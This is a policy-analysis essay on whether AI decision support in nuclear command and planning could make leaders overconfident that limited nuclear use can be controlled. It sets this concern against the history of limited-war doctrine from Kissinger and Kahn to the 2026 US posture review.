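# AI decision support and the belief that limited nuclear war can be controlled

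## Limited nuclear use, control and AI decision support: what the terms mean

Limited nuclear use is the deliberate use of a small number of nuclear weapons for a restricted purpose, by a state that means to avoid general nuclear war, in which each side launches a large-scale nuclear attack on the other's homeland. For example, a state might fire one or two nuclear weapons at an invading army to frighten the invader into a ceasefire. Whether general war follows depends largely on what the invader does next. Escalation control is the ability to keep a conflict from rising above a chosen level. Since the 1950s, some strategists and governments have held that a nuclear-armed state could have enough escalation control to use a few nuclear weapons and keep the war limited, while others have held that no one could count on it.

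AI decision support is machine-learning software, including language models, that gives people assessments, forecasts or options but does not make the decision. Armed forces already use it in conventional war. The worry about its nuclear role is that it will make leaders more confident than the facts warrant that they can control escalation. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues a related view, that AI will weaken deterrence by making decision-makers overconfident, especially in a crisis, and more willing to strike first at an enemy's nuclear forces. Calabria is mainly concerned with leaders who overestimate their chance of disarming the enemy. Overestimating the chance of keeping a nuclear exchange small is a separate mistake, but the first can easily lead to the second, because a leader who expects to destroy most of an opponent's weapons will also expect weak retaliation.

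### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that at least one party regards as critical and ending in nuclear use. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state's action leads to escalation the state did not foresee, usually because the action crossed a line that mattered to the rival. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

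Using a nuclear weapon to halt a conventional offensive would be deliberate escalation. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent near case of inadvertent escalation, from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which carry AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Had Pakistan guessed wrong and replied with a nuclear weapon, India would have set off an escalation that it presumably never intended. The standard example of a near case of accidental escalation is from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning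 system, Oko, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American missile attack.

Limited nuclear use is deliberate by definition, but control over it can fail in several ways. The opponent may choose to hit back harder. The strike may disable a radar the opponent needs for nuclear warning, so that an attack meant to be small looks like the start of a large one. Or a commander cut off from headquarters may launch by mistake. An estimate of escalation control has to cover all of these possibilities, as well as what happens after the first nuclear weapon detonates. The SIPRI definition, like much of the literature, covers events only up to that point.

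### Perceived and actual control

A leader who is losing a conventional war might believe that one nuclear strike has a 90% chance of ending the fighting. That 90% is perceived control, which is how likely the decision-maker thinks it is that the conflict will stay at the level they have chosen. Actual control is how likely this really is, which is unknown here. A weather forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days can count the wet ones to learn whether the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 90% of those days. No one can check the leader's estimate this way because there has never been a nuclear exchange. The only nuclear attacks in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, hit a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

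A little arithmetic shows why the belief matters even so. Suppose the leader considers only two outcomes of a strike: the fighting ends, or general nuclear war follows. Write *p* for the leader's probability that the fighting ends, *G* for the gain over not striking if it does, and *L* for the loss, again compared with not striking, if general war comes instead. The strike looks worthwhile when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *L*/*G* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

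At *p* = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9, so the leader will strike only if general war seems less than nine times as bad as a successful strike seems good. At *p* = 0.99 it is 99. Nine more percentage points of confidence therefore make the leader willing to risk a disaster eleven times as bad for the same gain. If the true probability were 0.5, the justified figure would be 1. A leader who thinks general war is ten thousand times as bad as a successful strike is good would not strike at 99% confidence, but only above 99.99%. Real leaders may not reason this way, but the calculation suggests that small changes in confidence near the top of the scale could matter a great deal for some leaders and not at all for others.

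Because the true chance is unknown, a critic cannot prove a leader overconfident by pointing to a track record. The critic has to argue instead that the leader's confidence rose from 70% to 90% because of an output that contained little or no information about how the opponent would respond. If the output did contain such information, the increase was justified.

Perceived control can also refer to different levels of war, with opposite effects on the incentive to use nuclear weapons. A leader who is confident that a conventional war will stay conventional has one less reason to use nuclear weapons early, while a leader who is confident that a nuclear strike will stay limited has one less reason to avoid using them.

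### Where AI enters the chain of decision

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Information moves through it in roughly five steps: sensors collect data, analysts or machines combine the data into one picture, someone assesses what it means, planners draw up options, and a head of state decides.

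AI can contribute to every step before the last. At the sensor step, Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). For the fusion step, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and pick out connections that analysts might miss. The assessment step involves judging whether a launch is an attack and what the other side is trying to do. At the options step, planners compare possible strikes, along with the effects and replies they expect from each.

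Claims at the sensor and fusion steps concern physical facts, and events soon confirm or refute most of them. Claims about how an opponent will respond to a nuclear strike enter only at the assessment and options steps. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which a system may do well, from telling whether it is a real threat, which requires political and military context the system may lack. Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. So if a planning tool produced the leader's 90%, it would have to base that number on something other than past cases, such as simulated wars or writing about nuclear strategy.

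Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that leaders warned of incoming missiles might have minutes to decide, while in other crises they might deliberate for days or weeks. Public discussion of nuclear AI focuses on the first case. A leader considering limited use is more likely to have days, which is long enough for staff to run models, compare options and produce a numerical estimate.

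### What is publicly known at the end of 2026

Much of this subject is secret, and the public accounts do not quite agree. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, although they mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Calabria goes further and thinks events have largely matched a 2018 suggestion by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that by 2040 an AI might advise humans on escalation without any connection to the launchers.

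Calabria gives evidence that major powers use AI to improve information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity in nuclear command systems. These uses are very different from advising on escalation. Software that protects a network, for example, does not help a president judge what an adversary will do. According to Agahi, American early warning still relies, as far as outsiders can tell, on semi-automated detection, with human operators interpreting the results. China is building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues note that no one had yet directly linked AI to that effort.

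US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has said it wants to make more use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Neither remark makes clear whether AI would help only with warning and data handling or also with judging an opponent's likely reply, which is the use that bears on escalation control.

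More AI adoption is happening just outside NC3. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, 2026), Daniel Boguslaw argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems for predicting missile launches and for "left of launch" action, which means using cyberattacks, sabotage or direct strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Such systems are used before any president faces a nuclear decision, and they help shape what the president has to decide.

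The boundary between nuclear and conventional military systems is blurred. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles with either kind of warhead, according to the SIPRI paper. Shanahan counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear system or could. A leader may therefore receive an assessment without knowing that AI has shaped it.

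### Promises of human control

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear use. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint 2022 paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China did so in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed the principle. Pakistan endorsed it the same year through the "Blueprint for Action" of an international summit on military AI. Su and colleagues found no clear official stance from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, though the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical".

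These commitments are political and not legally binding, and governments have been reluctant to let others write the rules. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in NC3. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. The committee vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did France, the United Kingdom and the United States, all three of which had already made the commitment themselves. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, observe that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. These votes do not prove that any state has abandoned the principle of human control. The American delegation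 objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook.

A state can keep a promise of human control to the letter while a model still influences the decision. A president might receive four options, each with a predicted probability that the enemy will stop fighting, choose the one marked 90%, and give the order in person. A human would have made the decision, but if a model produced the probabilities, and perhaps also discarded a fifth option before anyone saw it, the model would have had a good deal of influence over the outcome. The 2022 paper covers actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision as well as those that execute it, which seems broad enough to include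 the model's role here. However, Su and colleagues found that states have not specified which actions they mean, or agreed on what "human control" is. They also warn that officials may come to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own independent judgement. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

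### The argument in five premises, and its rival

The worry that AI will inflate confidence in limited nuclear war depends on five claims:

1. Nuclear doctrine has relied on a belief in escalation control whose truth is doubtful or unknown.
2. Earlier analytic tools, such as wargames and computer models, raised that belief faster than they raised actual control.
3. AI supplies the kinds of output on which the belief rests, such as target locations, damage estimates and forecasts of an opponent's reply.
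4. Users will treat those outputs as stronger evidence than they are.
5. Greater perceived control makes nuclear use more likely.

The second claim is a precedent, and the argument could hold without it because AI might mislead leaders even if older tools never did. The other claims matter more. If AI tools only ever locate launchers and filter false alarms, the third claim is only partly true, because those outputs don't predict what an enemy will decide. If officials discount machine forecasts, the fourth is false. The fifth could be false for a leader who regards general nuclear war as bad enough, as the arithmetic above shows, even though it looks almost like common sense. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They are surely not independent, and each can be partly true, so that figure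 only illustrates why the conclusion isn't settled just because every step is plausible.

Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, an objection that could weaken as models improve. Calabria worries that a more capable system may make fewer routine errors but also be more convincing when it misleads.

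The rival view is that better information reduces escalation. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help officials "understand escalation pathways", but insists that no responsible state can let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Agahi describes how AI might prevent false alarms by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by spotting a faulty sensor before its readings reach a commander. Faster processing could also give leaders more time to think. Despite his doubts, Shanahan lists better warning and better verification of arms control agreements among the possible stabilising effects. He thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits where AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching weapons, but this is not an argument against better information.

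Applied to escalation control, the rival view challenges the third and fourth claims. A leader who starts out 90% sure that escalation can be controlled might see an analysis in which the opponent escalates half the time, and decide against using nuclear weapons. AI would then have lowered perceived control and made nuclear use less likely. This requires that the analysis be sound and that the leader accept an unwelcome result as readily as a welcome one. The opponent's reaction also matters, because sensors that give one side a clearer picture may convince the other that its missiles are no longer safe.

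The two views can both be right. The same set of tools could reduce the risk of accidental escalation by cutting false alarms and raise the risk of deliberate escalation by creating unearned confidence in a limited strike.

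## Doctrines that assumed nuclear use could be limited

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States would deter aggression mainly through its capacity to retaliate with nuclear weapons at places of its own choosing. Critics called this massive retaliation. Once Soviet bombers could reach American cities, a president who carried out the threat would have risked the destruction of the United States, possibly over a small piece of territory in Asia. The doctrines of limited nuclear use that followed were mostly attempts to find a threat that an opponent might believe.

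### Kissinger's limited nuclear war and his second thoughts

Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, set out the best-known early doctrine of limited nuclear war in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He feared that Soviet leaders would advance in steps, each too small to justify all-out war, while the West kept waiting for a clearer provocation. He therefore wanted forces that could fight a small war with nuclear weapons. According to *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, these would be small, self-contained units that moved largely by air. The two sides might spare each other's strategic bomber bases and towns above a certain size or far from the battlefield. Washington would declare its limits in advance, keep negotiating during the fighting, and not seek unconditional surrender.

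Kissinger relied on fear of all-out war to make the Soviet Union stop. A limited victory, a limited defeat and a stalemate each had to seem better to both governments than all-out war. He recognized that the more one side won, the more tempted the loser would be to threaten all-out war, so a state that used nuclear weapons successfully would have to give up much of what it could have won. Michael Krepon's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) excerpts a passage in which Kissinger also conceded that the more closely a challenge approached the risks of all-out war, "the more difficult it will be to limit the conflict".

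Soviet spokesmen insisted that any use of nuclear weapons would lead to all-out war. Kissinger dismissed this as propaganda meant to stop the United States from developing a doctrine that suited it. He may have been right, since a government that expects to do badly in a limited nuclear war has good reason to deny that such a war is possible. But a strategist could dismiss a sincere warning in the same way, and Kissinger had no independent way to tell whether the Soviet warning was sincere.

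William Kaufmann, a political scientist who later advised the Pentagon, raised a different objection in a 1958 review that Arms Control Wonk quotes. He complained that Kissinger had ignored how people at home and abroad felt about nuclear weapons. West Germans had particular reason to object, because a 1955 NATO exercise, Carte Blanche, had simulated nuclear strikes in defence of their country that would have killed well over a million of them.

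Kissinger soon changed his emphasis. He published "Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear? A Reappraisal" in Daedalus' *Arms Control* issue (1960), and The Spectator (1961) reported that he now wanted stronger conventional forces, though he still thought limited wars might require nuclear weapons. One reason he gave in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961) was that the American armed services and the NATO allies disagreed about what a limited nuclear war would look like, so they could hardly expect Moscow to recognise the limits during a war. He still worried that the West would face what The Harvard Crimson quoted him as calling the "dread alternative of surrender or suicide" if it had too few options between the two. Gyamba's *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away* (2026) relates that after the Cold War he came to regard nuclear weapons as the ultimate threat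 more than as instruments of statecraft.

### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's shared risk

Herman Kahn, a former RAND analyst, gave the most detailed account of limited nuclear war in *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder has 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Kahn marked six thresholds where a firebreak, a line that both sides recognise, might stop escalation. Twenty-four of the rungs lie above the threshold he labelled "no nuclear use", and the two sides might stop and bargain at any of them. These rungs include a single exemplary strike in the region of the fighting, attacks on forces in the opponent's homeland, and a slow exchange of cities.

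Kahn thought that a state could use escalation dominance to make an opponent stop. By this he meant a marked advantage in some region of the escalation ladder, given what each side expects to happen on other rungs and how easily each could move to them. For example, a state might be losing a conventional war but be much better equipped for a nuclear war confined to the battlefield. If its opponent could not improve its own position by escalating further, the opponent would do best to settle. Kahn meant the ladder as a tool for inventing scenarios, not as a prediction, but readers could easily conclude from it that a leader chooses a rung and stays there.

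Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, gave a very different account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But the ground is sloped and slippery, so either can raise the risk that both fall by stepping closer to the edge. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can make it credibly because it only has to risk disaster, without deciding to cause one.

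Schelling thought a small nuclear strike works mainly by raising this shared risk. In a paper on the Berlin crisis that reached President Kennedy in 1961, he therefore argued that planners should choose targets mainly for what Soviet leaders would infer from the explosions, and only secondarily for the targets' military value. He reasoned that the opponent would stop for fear that the next step, or the one after it, might bring general war even if nobody wanted one.

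Schelling also doubted that the two sides could easily find a new stopping point after the first explosion. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is powerful because everyone recognises it, even though a small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large conventional raid. A limit of, say, ten kilotons per weapon lacks that recognition because ten is no more obvious a limit than twenty.

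Kahn treats control as an advantage that a well-armed state can build. In Schelling's account, a limited nuclear strike is frightening because control is incomplete, and the state that launches it shares the danger with its opponent. A leader who follows Schelling and feels certain that a strike will stay limited has misunderstood how it is meant to work.

### NATO's flexible response

American planners tried to build limits into nuclear war in the early 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, targeting policy aimed to reduce civilian deaths in some attacks by avoiding cities and concentrating on Soviet nuclear forces. These attacks would still have been very large. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued in a 1962 speech that the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American cities as long as its own were still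 standing.

NATO adopted a more gradual approach, flexible response, in December 1967, set out in MC 14/3. *On Limited War, Escalation Control, and Command, Control and Communications* (Waltensperger, 1986) quotes the alliance's promise of "appropriate responses, conventional and nuclear, to all levels of aggression". NATO would first try direct defence, fighting at the level the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would turn to deliberate escalation, which might include a demonstration explosion or strikes on selected military targets. General nuclear response came last. The drafters described deliberate escalation as raising, "but where possible controlling", the scope and intensity of the fighting. They expected the Soviet Union to stop because the costs and risks would come to outweigh what it hoped to gain.

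The allies needed the vagueness of "where possible" because they disagreed about when to use nuclear weapons. Many Europeans wanted early nuclear use to be likely, because a long conventional war would destroy their countries whether or not it spread to the superpowers' homelands. The Americans wanted to postpone nuclear use. A document that named the first target or the number of weapons would have exposed their disagreement. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair, whom Waltensperger also quotes, called flexible response "an elaborate experiment in conflict resolution", in which each side would have to test, learn and adapt during a war.

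NATO rehearsed limited nuclear use in a November 1983 exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, described in documents that the National Security Archive (2016) published, Orange, the imaginary Soviet side, had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. Blue's commanders asked for "initial limited use" of nuclear weapons against preselected fixed targets, which they meant as a signal. Orange kept advancing, so the commanders requested a second round, and by 11 November the two sides were in a full-scale nuclear war.

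The scenario is poor evidence about how the Soviet Union would have responded, because Orange's response was scripted. NATO wanted its staff to practise requesting and releasing nuclear weapons, and an Orange surrender after the first strike would have ended the practice early. The scenario does show that NATO's planners had prepared for the signal to fail, and that their next move was a larger attack. Limited use also grew into general war in Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon wargame held earlier that year.

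The real Soviet Union's reaction to the Able Archer exercise is better evidence about signalling. In 1990 a presidential advisory board on intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders had been "genuinely worried" that the exercise was cover for an attack, and that some Soviet forces had prepared to strike first or hit back. The board thought American analysts had made a grave error in assuming that because they knew the United States would not start a war, the Kremlin knew it too. Historians still dispute how serious the scare was. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer. But if one side could misread a peacetime exercise, it might well misread a nuclear explosion that the other side intended as a message.

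### From Schlesinger's options to PD-59

President Nixon disliked having to choose between killing tens of millions of civilians and doing nothing if the Soviets attacked. In January 1974 he signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which reflected the thinking of his defence secretary, James Schlesinger. Nixon ordered planners to prepare attacks that the enemy could recognise as limited in level, scope and duration. The attacks had to spare some targets the enemy valued, as hostages, and give the enemy time to reconsider. Nixon wanted to end any war early, "at the lowest level of conflict feasible".

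This doctrine assumed that Soviet leaders would notice what the United States had left standing, infer that it would be spared if they stopped, and decide that this was better than continuing. They would need accurate damage reports within hours, and they would have to interpret American restraint as an offer, not as weakness or a pause to reload. Schlesinger told senators that some limited nuclear attacks would kill relatively few people, but outside experts soon disputed his estimate.

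Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) recounts how Kissinger, by then running American foreign policy, asked the military for a limited nuclear option against a Soviet invasion of Iran. The officers first proposed hitting military targets near the Iranian border with nearly 200 nuclear weapons, which appalled him. They then proposed using about three, on two roads into Iran, and Kissinger worried that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, would think the president was timid. A strike of some size in between might have frightened Brezhnev without provoking him, but neither Kissinger nor the officers had any way to work out what that size was.

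President Carter issued directive PD-59 in July 1980. He wanted Soviet leaders to see that they could not win a nuclear war at any level, even by their own definition of winning. American forces would be able to strike Soviet troops, nuclear weapons, command posts and leaders, and to keep finding and hitting new targets in a war that might last for weeks. The assumed limit was looser than under NSDM-242. Soviet leaders were expected to stop because fighting on would gain them nothing and would threaten their own power.

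The plan relied much more on satellites, computers and communications than a single planned salvo did. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball soon argued that these systems would not survive long enough. Striking Soviet command posts might also leave no one able to order a ceasefire. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said in August 1980 that he had no illusions that anyone could closely control a nuclear war. He defended the policy anyway, because he thought it would make Soviet leaders less likely to start one.

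After the Cold War, American planners also prepared options against much weaker states. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* describes a declassified document that shows several regional states as targets. Planners had added ready-made strikes against such states to the national war plan, which had traditionally focused on Russia and China. These options assumed that nuclear use would stay limited because the target could not retaliate on a comparable scale. That is a much safer assumption than Russian or Chinese restraint, provided that Russia and China stay out.

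### The low-yield warhead

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review revived the debate about limited options against Russia. Officials feared that Russia might use one or two small nuclear weapons against NATO, believing that the United States would back down because its submarine and land-based missiles carried only much larger warheads. They therefore fitted a few submarine missiles with a low-yield warhead, the W76-2. They also told regional commanders to write nuclear use "in the most dire circumstances" into their war plans, according to The Japan Times' *Trump's nuclear weapons review boosts regional command roles* (2018).

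The doctrine assumed that nuclear use could be limited to a small strike and a small strike in reply. It also assumed that Russian leaders would stop, or preferably never begin, once they saw that the United States could answer in kind. The administration said the warhead would raise the threshold for nuclear use and denied that it wanted to fight nuclear wars.

In 2018, the political scientist Vipin Narang described what he called the discrimination problem. The missile that carries the W76-2 also carries much more powerful warheads, and a Russian radar operator cannot tell which kind is on board. Russia would have to wait for the explosion to learn that the attack was limited. Supporters can reply that Russia's leaders would lose little by waiting, because one missile could not disarm the country. That is a good answer if those leaders are confident that only one missile is coming, and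 if it is not heading for Moscow. A group of Democratic lawmakers urged President Biden to cut the warhead (Defense Daily, *Dem Lawmakers Urge Biden To Cut Low-Yield Warhead, Sea-Launched Nuke*), but he kept it.

### The American review of 2026

In October 2025, a speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee nomination hearing still cited a deterrence gap that the 2018 review had identified. In 2026 the second Trump administration decided against a full posture review across several departments and began an internal one at the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, and Admiral Correll of Strategic Command previewed its results in August. Colby said the public would not see the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials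 say* (2026).

*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes Colby as wanting limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". He had explained what he meant in a May speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026), which was mainly about fighting a limited war against a nuclear-armed major power. He rejected escalation dominance as unattainable at a reasonable cost and doubted that escalation would follow "neat or mechanical ladders". He argued that the United States should instead first prevent the aggressor from seizing and holding an ally's key territory. The aggressor would then have to choose between accepting a tolerable failure, as the strategy intends, and escalating, which would worsen its position and bring more countries into the war against it.

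Colby draws on Schelling's idea of war as bargaining, but he admits that an opponent fighting close to home may care more about the outcome than Americans do. In a pure contest of resolve, that opponent would probably prevail. His strategy therefore depends heavily on the conventional defence succeeding. If it fails, he says, American leaders would have to choose between accepting defeat and escalating "dangerously and unfavorably". A limited nuclear option would be most tempting at that point, when the opponent would also have the most to lose by giving in.

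Some Republicans think Colby has abandoned the main source of control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes their view, which is close to Kahn's, that an opponent will not dare to answer a small American strike with a large one if the United States dominates the higher rungs of escalation. The review reportedly plays down the strategic forces that such dominance would require. Colby answers that China also has nuclear weapons, so neither side can absolutely dominate. The association calls the older approach "as untested" as any other.

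Correll uses "escalation maneuver" for a range of moves from non-explosive weapons to "some kind of limited nuclear exchange" and beyond. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that a greater variety of launchers would make an opponent less sure what was in the region, and so raise the threshold for nuclear use. Nixon, by contrast, had wanted limits that the enemy could recognise. Uncertainty may help to deter a war, but during one it could make a limited strike harder to recognise as limited.

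Both officials said the United States had not changed its declared policy on when it might use nuclear weapons. Liang notes that they did not make clear whether additional weapons would be for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one. A 2022 report that Colby co-wrote recommended plans for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* that on 24 November 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the defence secretary to drop the plans, calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction".

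### The case for limited options, and Jervis's reply

Supporters of limited options can make a strong case without assuming that nuclear war is easy to control. An opponent might explode one small nuclear weapon to win a regional war. If the president can only ignore it or reply with a strike that leads to the destruction of American cities, the opponent will expect to be ignored. Colby argues that political leaders faced with a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute would probably refuse to act. A smaller threat is easier to believe, so it is more likely to prevent the war. Lyons (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that a force able to retaliate massively may still be inadequate if it lacks credible options in the region of the fighting. Allies who doubt American protection may also build their own nuclear weapons.

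The argument for limited options still applies if deterrence fails. Even if a limited reply had only a 20% chance of ending the war without general nuclear war, a president whose only other nuclear option was an all-out attack would be better off having it. Critics who think escalation is hard to control therefore need to explain why the president should have fewer choices. Their best explanation is that a president with a small option may use it when a president without one would have accepted a conventional defeat or a negotiated settlement.

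A made-up example shows where the deterrent effect comes from. An attacker values a piece of territory at 10 units and would lose 1,000 in a general nuclear war. The defender can threaten only general war, and the attacker thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the defender means it. The expected cost of attacking is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the attack looks worthwhile. Now give the defender a limited option. The attacker thinks the defender will use it with probability *c*, that it will do damage *D*, and that general war will follow with probability *r*. The limited option deters the attack if

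*c*(*D* + 1,000*r*) > 10.

With *c* = 0.6, *D* = 8 and *r* = 0.05, the left-hand side is 34.8 and the attacker does not invade. But if everyone knows that the strike will stay limited (*r* = 0), the left-hand side falls to 4.8, slightly less than under the old threat. In this example nearly all the deterrence comes from the danger of losing control, as Schelling would expect. With a much larger *D*, the strike could deter through its own damage or by defeating the invasion, which is closer to Kahn's idea.

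The defender also faces the risk of general war. The limited option deters best when the attacker thinks *r* is high, but the defender is most willing to use it when its own estimate of *r* is low. Both beliefs might be useful to the defender, but they can't both be right because they are about the same probability.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, attacked the reasoning behind PD-59 in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that American planners were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. In a conventional war, the side that destroys more of the enemy's forces can eventually protect its own country. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, neither can protect itself this way, because the side losing the battlefield exchange can still destroy the other's cities.

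Jervis concluded that the outcome depends on which side is more willing to risk general war, so an advantage at one level of escalation does not decide it. A state with fewer weapons but more at stake may be the more willing. He also found the official picture of Soviet leaders inconsistent. If they are cautious enough to be deterred by the risk of general war, the United States does not need to match them at every level. If that risk does not deter them, it is hard to see why a matching American strike would.

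Jervis's argument weakens Kahn's position more than Schelling's. Jervis accepted that a state might use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and raise the risk of escalation, but denied that this required a superior force for every kind of nuclear war. A defender of limited options could answer that resolve depends partly on capability, since a leader with only very large weapons may be unwilling to use even one. This is a fair argument for having a few small weapons, but it gives little support to the belief that the opponent will stop after they are used.

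### Soviet, Russian and Chinese views

Soviet writers were sceptical of controlled nuclear exchanges from the start. *Military Strategy* (1962), edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, held that a local war would inevitably grow into a general one if the nuclear powers were drawn in. By the 1970s Soviet planners gave more thought to wars that began with conventional fighting, but public statements still denied that a nuclear war could be limited. A 1987 American intelligence estimate, published by the National Security Archive, judged that Soviet leaders would try to strike first if they had convincing evidence that the United States was about to launch its strategic forces, for instance during a war in Europe. They would also have had to weigh the likely devastation of their own country. Keeping an American strategic missile strike limited would have depended on Soviet leaders not mistaking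 it for the start of a larger attack.

Russia became much more interested in limited use after the Soviet collapse left it with weak conventional forces. In 1999 three Russian officers, Levshin, Nedelin and Sosnovsky, published an article on using nuclear weapons to de-escalate a war. They described a series of increasingly severe steps, beginning with a demonstration strike. Russian military writers have since discussed measured or "dosed" damage, which would be enough to convince an opponent that it has more to lose than to gain, but not enough to make it retaliate on a larger scale. The right dose depends on the opponent's values and politics, so planners must predict how much damage a foreign government will accept and at what point it will become angry enough to escalate.

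In 2018, American officials called this a doctrine of "escalate to de-escalate", in which Russia would use a nuclear weapon early to freeze its gains. Other specialists, including Olga Oliker, found little evidence of such a low threshold in official doctrine. Russia's 2010 and 2014 doctrines reserved nuclear use in a conventional war for threats to the existence of the state, and its newer conventional missiles allowed it to inflict limited damage without nuclear weapons. A November 2024 revision widened the condition to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia did not use nuclear weapons during its 2022 retreats in Ukraine, which is some evidence against a low threshold, although Ukraine is not a member of NATO and could not threaten the Russian state. Both camps accept that Russian planners have considered using a limited strike to end a war on acceptable terms,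 and they disagree mainly about when Russia would do so.

North Korea may be moving towards a similar doctrine. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025), inferred from the regime's statements that it was shifting towards limited nuclear use "with the goal of managing escalation and ending a conflict quickly". North Korea would then be relying on the much stronger United States to show restraint after a nuclear strike on an American ally.

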